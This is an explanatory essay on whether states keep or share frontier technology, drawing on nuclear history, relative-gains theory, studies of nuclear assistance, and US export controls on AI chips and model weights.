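# Keeping or Sharing Frontier Technology: Military Advantage, Proliferation Control and Strategic Stability

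## What is withheld, from whom, and what stability means

A state that is first to build a powerful technology has to decide who else may have it. It can keep it to itself, share it with allies or paying customers, or let it spread. The decision matters most for frontier technology, the most capable form of a technology that anyone has at a given time. Governments have faced this decision over atomic energy, encryption and satellite navigation, and now face it over artificial intelligence (AI).

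In 1946 the United States alone had atomic bombs. It had to decide what to tell Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the bomb, what to tell the Soviet Union, a wartime partner that was becoming a rival, and what its own companies could know and own. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress treated all three in much the same way. It barred the government from exchanging information with other nations, including Britain, even about industrial uses of atomic energy, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took ownership of all fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the explosive in an atomic bomb) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon within a reasonable time. Congress also ended patents on inventions useful only for making that material or for putting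 it into weapons.

### Three gaps

The act kept open three gaps that are easy to confuse. The first was between the United States and its rival, the Soviet Union, which had no bomb. The second was between the United States and its allies. The third was within the United States, between what the armed forces and the agencies that arm them could use and what private citizens and companies could use.

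In 1946, civilian and military control of atomic weapons in the United States were not fully separate. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept almost the entire stockpile under President Harry Truman, because of fears that the military might use the weapons prematurely. But the commission made bombs for the armed forces and answered to the president. Private companies could not own any fissile material.

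Any one of these gaps can be wide while another is narrow. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, as Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, provided for full exchange of scientific research between Americans and Britons working on the same problems. The gap between the two allies was fairly narrow at that point, while both governments kept the Soviet Union out. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the gap between the rivals had mostly closed, but neither allowed private citizens to have them. Americans can buy good American-made night-vision devices with few restrictions, but they need a government licence to send them abroad. In this case the gap between soldiers and civilians is small, while export licensing is meant to keep the gap between states large.

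### Dual use, denial and lead time

Atomic energy was hard to ration because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In a joint declaration, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada offered basic science to any nation that would reciprocate, but withheld the details of industrial use on the ground that military work depended largely on the same methods (*November 15, 1945*, Truman Library, 1945). Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written for the State Department, described peaceful and military development as "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. A country that learned to run reactors for electricity would have learned a good part of what it needed to make a bomb.

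Congress had the same difficulty in domestic law. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of the 1946 act would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators had difficulty separating the two, so the final version controlled nearly all of this information. The control applied as soon as anyone produced the information, even a private person with no government contract. Officials later called such information "born classified".

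Congress feared proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. It responded with denial, a policy of stopping others from getting a technology, or delaying them. Delay is often the realistic aim, and its usual measure is lead time, the time between one party having a capability and a rival having its equal.

A government deciding whether to share can only guess at its lead time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, gave a range of four to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

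Lead time is also a way to measure the value of a secret. The committee that forwarded the report by Barnard and colleagues considered what would happen if the United States disclosed enough for other governments to judge its plan for international control. If a country already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years, the committee thought the disclosure might save it up to one year, or a fifth of the lead. But the committee seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could meet the five-year schedule.

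### Materials, machines, knowledge and software

How well denial can work depends a good deal on what a state is trying to withhold. Materials are the easiest to withhold. Barnard and colleagues explained that uranium is the only substance found in nature in significant abundance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can help, but only with uranium to start the process. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote, preventing its misuse would be far harder. A supplier can also weigh the material it hands over and ask for it back. Congress ordered the commission to recall material from any user who broke its rules or used it for a purpose other than the one on the application.

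Big machines are also fairly easy to withhold. A reactor is easy to count and stays where it is built, and a government can license the companies that make its parts. Knowing what goes on inside takes more effort. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of guarding against diversion.

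Knowledge is harder to withhold, because other people can work it out. Competent physicists around the world knew the main scientific findings behind the bomb in 1946. Secrecy can still matter, sometimes by luck. Quist relates that in 1940 American scientists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would serve well as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Because the American result was unpublished, it could not alert them to their error. A more careful German experiment would have removed the American advantage without a spy or a leak.

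Software is the hardest of all to keep once someone has gained access to it. A file can be copied exactly, in minutes or hours, at almost no cost. The owner still has the original and may not notice that it was copied. The commission's power of recall has no equivalent for software, because someone who returns a file can keep another copy.

These categories overlap in practice, because software needs machines to run on. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. In response, several of the works focus on the advanced chips that AI needs, which they treat as the counterpart of fissile material. Chips are at least physical objects that someone has to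 manufacture and ship.

### Strategic stability

A state's decision to keep or share a technology can change how dangerous its relations with a rival are. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up their arms. Nuclear strategists developed the idea in the 1950s and have never quite agreed on its limits. This definition is the narrowest of three common uses that James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, sets out in Colby and Gerson's collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). Some people use the term for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and others for peaceful relations in general. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* also uses the narrow definition. It is the most useful one for judging a technology, because one can ask whether a particular weapon strengthens or weakens those incentives.

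Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns incentives to strike first. The early American Atlas and Titan missiles needed fuelling before launch, which could take longer than a Soviet missile needed to arrive, so a Soviet first strike might have caught them on the ground. That gave Soviet leaders a reason to attack early in a crisis and American leaders a reason to launch before they lost the chance. Each side could see the other's reason, which strengthened its own. The United States eased the problem by moving to solid-fuel missiles in hardened silos and to missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not expect to find.

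The number of warheads on each missile matters in a similar way, because missiles with many warheads make striking first more tempting. As a simplified example, suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles by firing 20, and have 80 left. If every missile carries one warhead, firing all 100 destroys only 50, and the attacker has none left against the enemy's remaining 50. For similar reasons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a joint statement of June 1990 (held by the George H.W. Bush Library) to seek fewer warheads per missile, and gave priority to forces that could survive an attack.

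Arms race stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns incentives to build more weapons. Missile defence is the standard example. A modest set of interceptors might fail against a full attack but still stop the few missiles a rival has left after a first strike. The rival then has a reason to build more missiles so that enough get through, which gives the defender a reason to build more interceptors. The two superpowers limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to develop the theory, traces the treaty to this reasoning in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's collection.

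On this account, a rival's new weapons are not always bad for stability. Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces the United States could not destroy. Some senators wondered why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, and McNamara answered that the Soviets would consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were vulnerable. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, analysts increasingly apply the same standard to cyber capabilities and AI, where what counts as a first strike or a surviving force is much less obvious.

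### What a frontier AI model is

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems in existence at a given time. Its core is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Training can occupy many thousands of chips for months. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

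A model's weights are just a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so anyone who obtains the weights can skip the most expensive step.

Developers offer their models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own computers and let users send requests over the internet. Users then get answers but never the weights, and the developer can record what people ask, refuse some requests and cut off customers. Developers can also publish the weights. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can withhold improved versions, but it cannot take back the copies already downloaded, which will keep working.

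As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models and keep the weights private. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

Private firms, not armies, build these systems. In 1946 the American government owned the nuclear plants and material, and could decide by statute who would learn what. Today a government that wants to withhold a frontier model has to act through the company that built it for sale, and its own armed forces usually get the technology as customers.

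### Four positions

Most views on what a state should do with a frontier technology fall into one of four positions. The first is that the leading state should keep its lead and deny the technology to rivals for as long as it can. The second is that it should share the technology with allies and customers, on terms that let it enforce conditions or withdraw access. The third is that only a few states should have the technology, each strong enough to check the others. The fourth is that the technology should spread widely or come under common control, so that no state or small group holds it alone.

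## How states weigh keeping a technology against sharing it

The most obvious reason for a state to keep a frontier technology is military. Forces with a weapon, a sensor or a code-breaking method that no rival has can win fights they would otherwise lose, and their government can sometimes get its way without fighting. A government can also bargain with a technology that only it has, promising access to states that do what it wants and refusing it to states that don't, but this stops working once another seller appears. A country whose firms are the only suppliers can also charge every foreign buyer more, and economists call the extra profit that comes from having no competitor a rent.

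Sharing has other benefits. An ally that has the technology is stronger and can contribute more to a common defence. Sales bring in revenue, and a customer that depends on the supplier for fuel, parts or updates has a reason to stay on good terms. Sharing can also make a rival less afraid, which matters if the rival is considering a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later.

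A state can gain from sharing a technology even with an enemy. An accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion anywhere endangers everyone, so experienced nuclear states have good reason to teach others how to prevent one, but they have not always done so. *Keep your enemies safer*, a study of such transfers, describes how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Britain, France and the Soviet Union but withheld key techniques from China and Pakistan. It attributes the difference partly to the complexity of the techniques. Scientists can share the more complex ones only by working closely with the other side, and they need a lot of trust to do that without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

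### When a state refuses a deal that benefits both sides

A state's absolute gain from a deal is how much better off the deal makes it. Its relative gain is how much more it gains than the other party. Suppose a joint project is worth 6 to one state and 10 to another. Both gain in absolute terms, but the first state gains 4 less than the second.

In the 1980s, scholars known as liberal institutionalists argued that self-interested states could cooperate even without a world government to enforce their promises. They reasoned from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. The political science blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives a typical version. If both players cooperate, each loses 1. If both cheat, each loses 5. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other loses 10.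 Over three rounds, two players who always cheat lose 15 each, while two who always cooperate lose 3 each. Players who expect to keep meeting can threaten to cheat in return, and international institutions can help by showing who has cheated.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that this misread the realists, who stress power and the lack of any authority above states. Cheating is one obstacle to cooperation, but a state may also turn down a deal that everyone would honour, because its partner would gain more and might later use the difference against it. Grieco wrote this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is the state's utility, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. In the example above, the first state's utility is 6 − 4k, so it refuses the deal if k is above 1.5. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing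 allies and high between adversaries, especially where the payoffs could add to military strength.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced k to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a preference. In Powell's model, each state cares only about its own wealth, but either can attack the other. If war costs little, a state that gains more from cooperation can use its advantage to take what the other has, so the other foresees this and refuses the deal. If war costs enough, the advantage has no military use and the deal can go ahead. Two states can therefore cooperate in one period and refuse in another, even though their preferences are the same, because the cost of war has changed.

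Applied to technology, Powell's result implies that a state has good reason to refuse a mutually beneficial transfer when the recipient would gain more from it, could turn the gain into military strength, and could then use force without unbearable losses. Two countries with nuclear forces that can survive an attack would suffer so much in a war that many unequal deals between them should be safe. A technology that might let one of them destroy the other's forces in a first strike is an exception, because if it worked, its owner could go to war without suffering such losses. When only two states compete, whatever one gains on the other is the other's loss, but when there are several, a state that refuses a deal may see a third country take its place and pull ahead of it.

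The blog post draws a harsher conclusion from Powell, that much of the debate was over rival assumptions about what states want, which no evidence could settle. On this view, how threatened a state is explains its concern for relative gains, which seems right. The post also argues that all gains are relative when states bargain over anything worth fighting for, because a larger share for one side leaves a smaller share for the other. This argument fits a border better than a reactor design, which two countries can both use. But the military advantage of being the only country with the design disappears once the other has it too.

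### Who gave away the means to make a bomb

Several states have helped others build nuclear weapons, which they would not have done if they cared only about staying ahead. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig concluded that the supplier's strategic position was the most important factor in explaining this help. An earlier paper, *The Nuclear Revolution, Relative Gains, and International Nuclear Assistance*, stated the core of the argument, which is that states give nuclear help to constrain more powerful states.

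In this theory, a new nuclear state threatens some states more than others. Kroenig (2010) explained why in a Cato Institute talk, also titled *Exporting the Bomb*. He calls a state powerful relative to another if it could invade the other with ground troops. Once the other state gets the bomb, the powerful state can no longer invade safely or credibly threaten to. It may get drawn into a regional crisis. It has to spend diplomatic and intelligence effort on watching the new nuclear state, and its offers of protection are worth less to countries that can protect themselves. A state that could never have invaded suffers none of these losses, and may benefit if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival.

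Kroenig drew three predictions from this. A state is less likely to help a country it could invade. It is more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy. It is less likely to help anyone if it depends on a superpower for its own security, because superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere and press their dependants to stop it.

For his tests, Kroenig defined "sensitive nuclear assistance" as help with designing and building nuclear weapons, the transfer of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants that can make such material. These plants either enrich uranium, concentrating its explosive form, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The definition leaves out research and power reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, and the bombers and missiles that might carry a weapon. Kroenig counted only cases that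 appeared in at least two sources, and listed them in a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (2009).

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
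| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment |

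Kroenig's study of suppliers used data from 1951 to 2000. According to *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from IGERT, the American training programme that supported the research, he counted nuclear-armed states and states that had mastered parts of the process for making nuclear fuel as possible suppliers. Every state without nuclear weapons was a possible recipient. He estimated statistically which conditions made a transfer more likely, then checked the results against historical cases.

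The evidence supported all three predictions. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, were also less likely to supply help, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). Money explained little, since suppliers often gave sensitive help for little or no payment. For example, the Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for its enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960.

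The help seems to have mattered a great deal to the states that received it. Kroenig describes how a proven design saves a recipient from inventing its own, and how visiting technicians pass on skills that documents don't contain. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. He counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three of which (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, he estimates that such help multiplied a state's risk of getting the bomb about eightfold, or a little over fourfold among states that already had a weapons programme. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide, since many of the recipients wanted a bomb before anyone helped them.

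### France and Israel

In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. Over the next several years France built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Israeli desert. It also handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon.

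Each part of Kroenig's theory fits the case. France and Israel had a common enemy in Egypt, which supported the rebellion France was fighting in Algeria and led the Arab states opposed to Israel. France had learned in the Suez crisis of 1956 how little military force it could still use in the region, so an Israeli bomb would restrict Egypt much more than it would restrict France. France was also building its own nuclear force, which limited the effect of American pressure.

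The United States had turned down Israel's requests for the same help and tried to stop France from providing it. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, an account of a talk by Kroenig, cites a 1963 American intelligence estimate that warned a regional clash could accidentally escalate into one between the superpowers. France and the United States, though allies, reached opposite conclusions about the transfer because only the United States had much to lose from it.

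The Soviet Union's nuclear help to China is harder for the theory to explain. Soviet troops could have entered China, so the theory's first prediction implies that Moscow should have refused. Kroenig answers that the two countries shared an enemy, the United States, and that Soviet leaders feared an American attack on China after a crisis over Taiwan in 1958. The Soviet Union stopped helping in 1960. Michael recounts in a review of Kroenig's book, *Exporting the Bomb*, that by the late 1960s Soviet leaders were considering an attack on the arsenal they had helped to create.

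### Few cases, and how Kroenig coded them

The table lists twelve recipients and fourteen pairs of supplier and recipient. France is the supplier in five pairs, and China and Pakistan in three each. Kroenig's data include a very large number of pairs of states that might have traded nuclear secrets in a given year, but the findings depend on these fourteen, and so largely on what three governments did. Sigal, in a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, points out that any theory of proliferation has few cases to work with and that Kroenig's definitions leave even fewer. He wonders whether each case is so peculiar that generalising gets in the way of understanding it.

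Britain is the most awkward omission from Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*. Wellerstein (2012) observes in his review of the book that the United States essentially accepted that British work on the wartime bomb project would lead to a British bomb, yet Kroenig's definition does not count this as sensitive assistance. The case also falls outside the years the study covers. A much stronger state was helping a weaker one, which should be rare under Kroenig's theory. But when Congress cut Britain off in 1946, it behaved much as Kroenig would predict.

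Egypt shows that how a case is coded can matter a great deal. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig cites Egypt as a country that kept looking for a nuclear supplier and was turned down, but his table lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help from 1980.

Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks Kroenig's theory works exceptionally well for France and Israel, where open archives document who made the decisions and why. He is much less sure about Pakistan. A. Q. Khan, a leading scientist in its weapons programme, supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of smugglers and private firms. Kroenig holds that Khan had the government's support, and that Pakistani leaders wanted to make trouble for the United States when relations were bad. Wellerstein replies that the model treats a state as a single consistent actor, which Pakistan was not. A sum too small to affect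 a national economy can be very tempting to an individual, so money may have motivated the people who made the deals even if it matters little to states. He also finds it unclear what Kroenig means in practice by calling the model "probabilistic".

Michael likewise thinks that Kroenig underrates money. He points to North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's to Iran, and says that money held Khan's network together. Sigal doubts that powerful states opposed proliferation as firmly as Kroenig's theory requires. He writes that American intelligence detected the Israeli programme in early 1958, but that President Kennedy settled for occasional one-day visits to Dimona under tight Israeli control. In the 1980s the United States put Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's bomb.

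The objections most weaken the theory's claims about networks and divided governments. They weaken the finding on common enemies less, partly because another scholar reached the same finding with far more data.

### Why states supply civilian nuclear help

Matthew Fuhrmann studied the ordinary trade in nuclear reactors, fuel and training. For *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), he assembled more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies.

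In 2005, for example, the United States agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so by the usual standard it should not have received American nuclear fuel or reactor parts. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice defended the deal to Congress by calling India a "natural partner" and a potential "pillar of stability" in Asia. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann interprets the deal as an effort to balance China's rising power.

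Fuhrmann also found that a country's promise not to build weapons did little to win it civilian help. States that were pursuing nuclear weapons were actually more likely to receive it, and states that had legally renounced them were less likely to. (Whether the help itself then led to more bombs is disputed.)

Fuhrmann and Kroenig agree that suppliers consider the balance of power first and are more generous to states that share an enemy with them. Their findings differ on which states do the supplying. In Kroenig's data, powerful states rarely provide the means of making a nuclear bomb, and the United States does not appear as a supplier at all. In civilian nuclear trade, the superpowers were eager suppliers. Fuhrmann's case studies include American cooperation with Iran before its revolution and Soviet cooperation with Libya. It seems that a strong state will readily share a version of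 a technology that it thinks will not reduce its military advantage.

Fuhrmann examined ten cases of cooperation that his statistical model did not predict. Three involve pairs of countries that Kroenig counts as cases of sensitive assistance: Italy and Iraq, Germany and Brazil, and China and Algeria. Strategy therefore explains some of the most consequential transfers poorly. Fuhrmann considered whether suppliers were seeking favor with oil producers, which would fit Iraq and Algeria, but he found no significant support when he tested the idea further across all his data.

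### An illustration: when is keeping better?

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars or anything else that measures benefit to the state. The choice depends on five quantities:

- b is the value, per month, of being the only one to have the technology.
- T is the number of months until the rival catches up unaided.
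- d is the number of months that sharing takes off T.
- s is the benefit, per month, of sharing.
- K is the expected cost of a preventive attack that sharing would remove. It is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage, and it is zero if the rival is not a recipient.

A state that keeps the technology has it alone for T months, which is worth b × T. A state that shares has its advantage over the rival for only T − d months, but collects s for all T months and avoids K. That is worth b × (T − d) + s × T + K. Taking b × (T − d) from both sides leaves a simple rule. Keeping is better when

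b × d > s × T + K.

The left side is what the state loses by shortening its lead, and the right side is what it gets in return. If b = 10, T = 7, s = 2 and K = 4, the right side is 18. When sharing saves the rival two months, the left side is 20, so the state should keep the technology. When sharing saves the rival only one month, the left side is 10, so the state should share. The two sides are equal at 1.8 months.

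Suppose the state shares only with an ally. The rival gets nothing directly, so K is zero, but d may still be above zero because allies leak. The right side falls to 14, and sharing is now better if it shortens the lead by less than 1.4 months. More generally, when K is zero, keeping is better if sharing would shorten the lead by more than the fraction s/b, which is one fifth here. In 1946, American officials weighed a disclosure that they thought might shorten their lead by a fifth. At these invented values, neither choice would have been clearly better.

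The formula leaves out a lot, including uncertainty. A government has to guess T, and it may know even less about d, because it cannot be sure how a buyer will use a dual-use product. Fuhrmann describes how Iraq was under an embargo that exempted medical equipment when, in 1998, it ordered several machines for breaking up kidney stones and 120 extra electronic switches as spare parts. The same switch can detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany approved the machines, but the spare parts never arrived.

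It also treats both choices as final, but a state that keeps a technology today can still share it next year, whereas it usually cannot take back what it has shared, least of all software. This is a reason to wait when the numbers are close. Waiting has a disadvantage if other suppliers are about to enter the market, because s will then shrink.

Recipients can also change sides. In the 1960s the United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it, and after the 1979 revolution both belonged to a hostile government. The formula omits this risk, as well as the risks that recipients will cause accidents or pass the technology on. It also omits the possibility that a rival will work harder because it has been shut out, which would make T shorter for a state that keeps the technology than for one that shares it. It counts nothing after month T, although an alliance can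 bring benefits for decades and a brief monopoly might, for some technologies, bring lasting dominance. It also combines all gains and losses into one total for the state, although a company may collect the revenue and the armed forces may bear the risk.

Even so, the symbols help show where the four main positions disagree. People who want the leading state to keep its lead think that b is large, and that d is too, because a transfer would save the rival a lot of time. People who would share with allies and customers think that s is large and trust their conditions to keep d small. People who would limit the technology to a few states that check one another think that K is large wherever a rival is strong enough to attack, but they oppose further spread because they expect it to do damage that the formula leaves out. People who favour wide access or common control also think that s is large,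 especially if it includes the benefit to every country and not just to the supplier. They tend to agree that b is large for whoever holds the technology alone, and they see that as the danger.

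## How access is controlled

A government that has decided who should have a technology still has to keep it from everyone else. It can classify information, require licences for exports, agree on common rules with other suppliers, or supply the technology with conditions attached. AI companies have added their own controls. These instruments differ in what they cover, who makes the decisions, how anyone checks compliance, and what they cannot control.

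### Secrecy

Governments ordinarily keep information secret by classifying it. In the United States, an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009 governs the classification of information that the government produces, owns or controls. Officials label information "confidential" if its release could damage national security, "secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "top secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. To see classified information, a person must hold a security clearance, sign a promise not to disclose it, and need it for their work.

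The 1946 act controls atomic energy information more strictly, through a rule known as "born classified" or "born secret". The rule covers "restricted data", which Congress defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. This data is secret from the start and stays secret until the government, originally through the Atomic Energy Commission and now through the Department of Energy, decides that publishing it would do no harm.

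The rule matters most for private research. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home is not allowed to publish it. To keep most other private inventions secret, the government has to use the patent system. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year, and it can renew the order.

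The government enforces secrecy by vetting people, tracking documents, inspecting contractors' premises and prosecuting leaks. These measures don't stop a foreigner from making the same discovery, and they work poorly on people who never agreed to keep a secret. In 1979 the government won a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no clearance and had pieced the design together from open sources and interviews. A newspaper then printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court could rule on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

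### Export licensing

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreigners. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of weapons (and, until 1996, most encryption software). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

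The bureau keeps a control list in which every item has a code. The most advanced chips come under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for physical goods. In place of the A, a D would mean software and an E would mean technology, in the sense of know-how. Each entry indicates the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence.

End-user and end-use rules can require a licence even if the control list does not. An ordinary machine tool may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign organisations it considers a risk, or if the seller knows the buyer will use the tool to build missiles. Knowing includes having good reason to suspect, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking what the buyer plans to do.

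The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to some goods that never enter the United States. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip with American software or machines, the bureau can treat the chip as a product of American technology and require a licence to ship it to a third country. The rule works because most advanced chip factories need American tools and cannot risk losing them. It does not apply to supply chains that use no American technology.

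The "deemed export" rule applies inside the United States. If an engineer in California explains controlled chipmaking know-how to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to Iran, and the employer needs a licence first. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, as well as published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. Employers comply by checking the nationality of their staff and restricting access to files and rooms. The government can audit the files, but it has no practical way to monitor conversations or recover what people remember when they go home.

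### A licence application from start to finish

Nvidia needs a license to sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to a company in China. Until recently, officials reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that they refused unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved some chips to case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application without presuming refusal. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions. President Trump had announced the change a month earlier, with a 25% fee to the government in exchange, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

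The chip must first fall below two performance thresholds. Its total processing performance (TPP) must be under 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chip must also exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and its memory speed is 4,800 gigabytes a second. The newer B200 doesn't qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

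Nvidia must then certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The total computing power of the H200s sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half that of the H200s shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. If Nvidia has shipped 300,000 for use in the United States, it can send up to 150,000 to China and Macau. If 145,000 have already gone, an application for another 10,000 would exceed that limit.

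Nvidia must also confirm in the application that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and that no such user will access them over the internet. Because the buyer is a cloud company, Nvidia must find out how the buyer screens its customers, how it guards the building, and which of its intended remote customers come from China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places. The buyer must not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not cover.

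The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials 90 days from when the bureau registers an application to settle it or refer it to the president. Time spent on some steps, such as a check on the buyer abroad, does not count toward the limit. The State, Defense and Energy departments each recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from the departments, and a department that objects to the outcome can appeal. In the version of the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), a more senior committee then has 11 days to decide by majority vote. A department that loses the vote has five days to appeal to a board chaired by the commerce secretary, and after that only the president can settle the matter.

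If the bureau approves the sale, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

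After the sale, Nvidia must keep its records for five years, and a deliberate false statement can lead to a prison sentence. The bureau can send officers to check whether the chips are where they should be, though in China they need the government's cooperation. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* covers the bureau's power to revoke or suspend a licence after issuing it, but by then the buyer may have the chips.

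The checks on the chips are stronger than the checks on who uses them. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance in an afternoon, but the bureau has to rely largely on the Shanghai company's own screening to know who is using the chips two years later.

### Supplier groups

A licence requirement achieves little if a foreign company will sell the same thing. Some states that make a technology therefore form a supplier group and agree on common rules for exporting it. The Western allies formed the first important one, CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls), in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom kept a nuclear list, a munitions list and an industrial list that included computers and other dual-use goods.

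CoCom had no founding treaty and made decisions by consensus. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and a single objection could stop the sale. Each member enforced the controls through its own customs officers and courts, and some were much stricter than others. CoCom itself had a staff of 14 in the 1980s and could not punish a company or a government. It had 17 members when it closed in March 1994, after the end of the Cold War.

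Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states set up in 1996. It now has 42 members, including Russia and Ukraine but not China. The members agree on a list of arms and a list of dual-use goods, and each decides for itself which exports to license. They also tell one another about arms deliveries and refused licences, so a government can see whether a buyer it turned away is trying elsewhere. The arrangement is not legally binding and is not directed at any named country.

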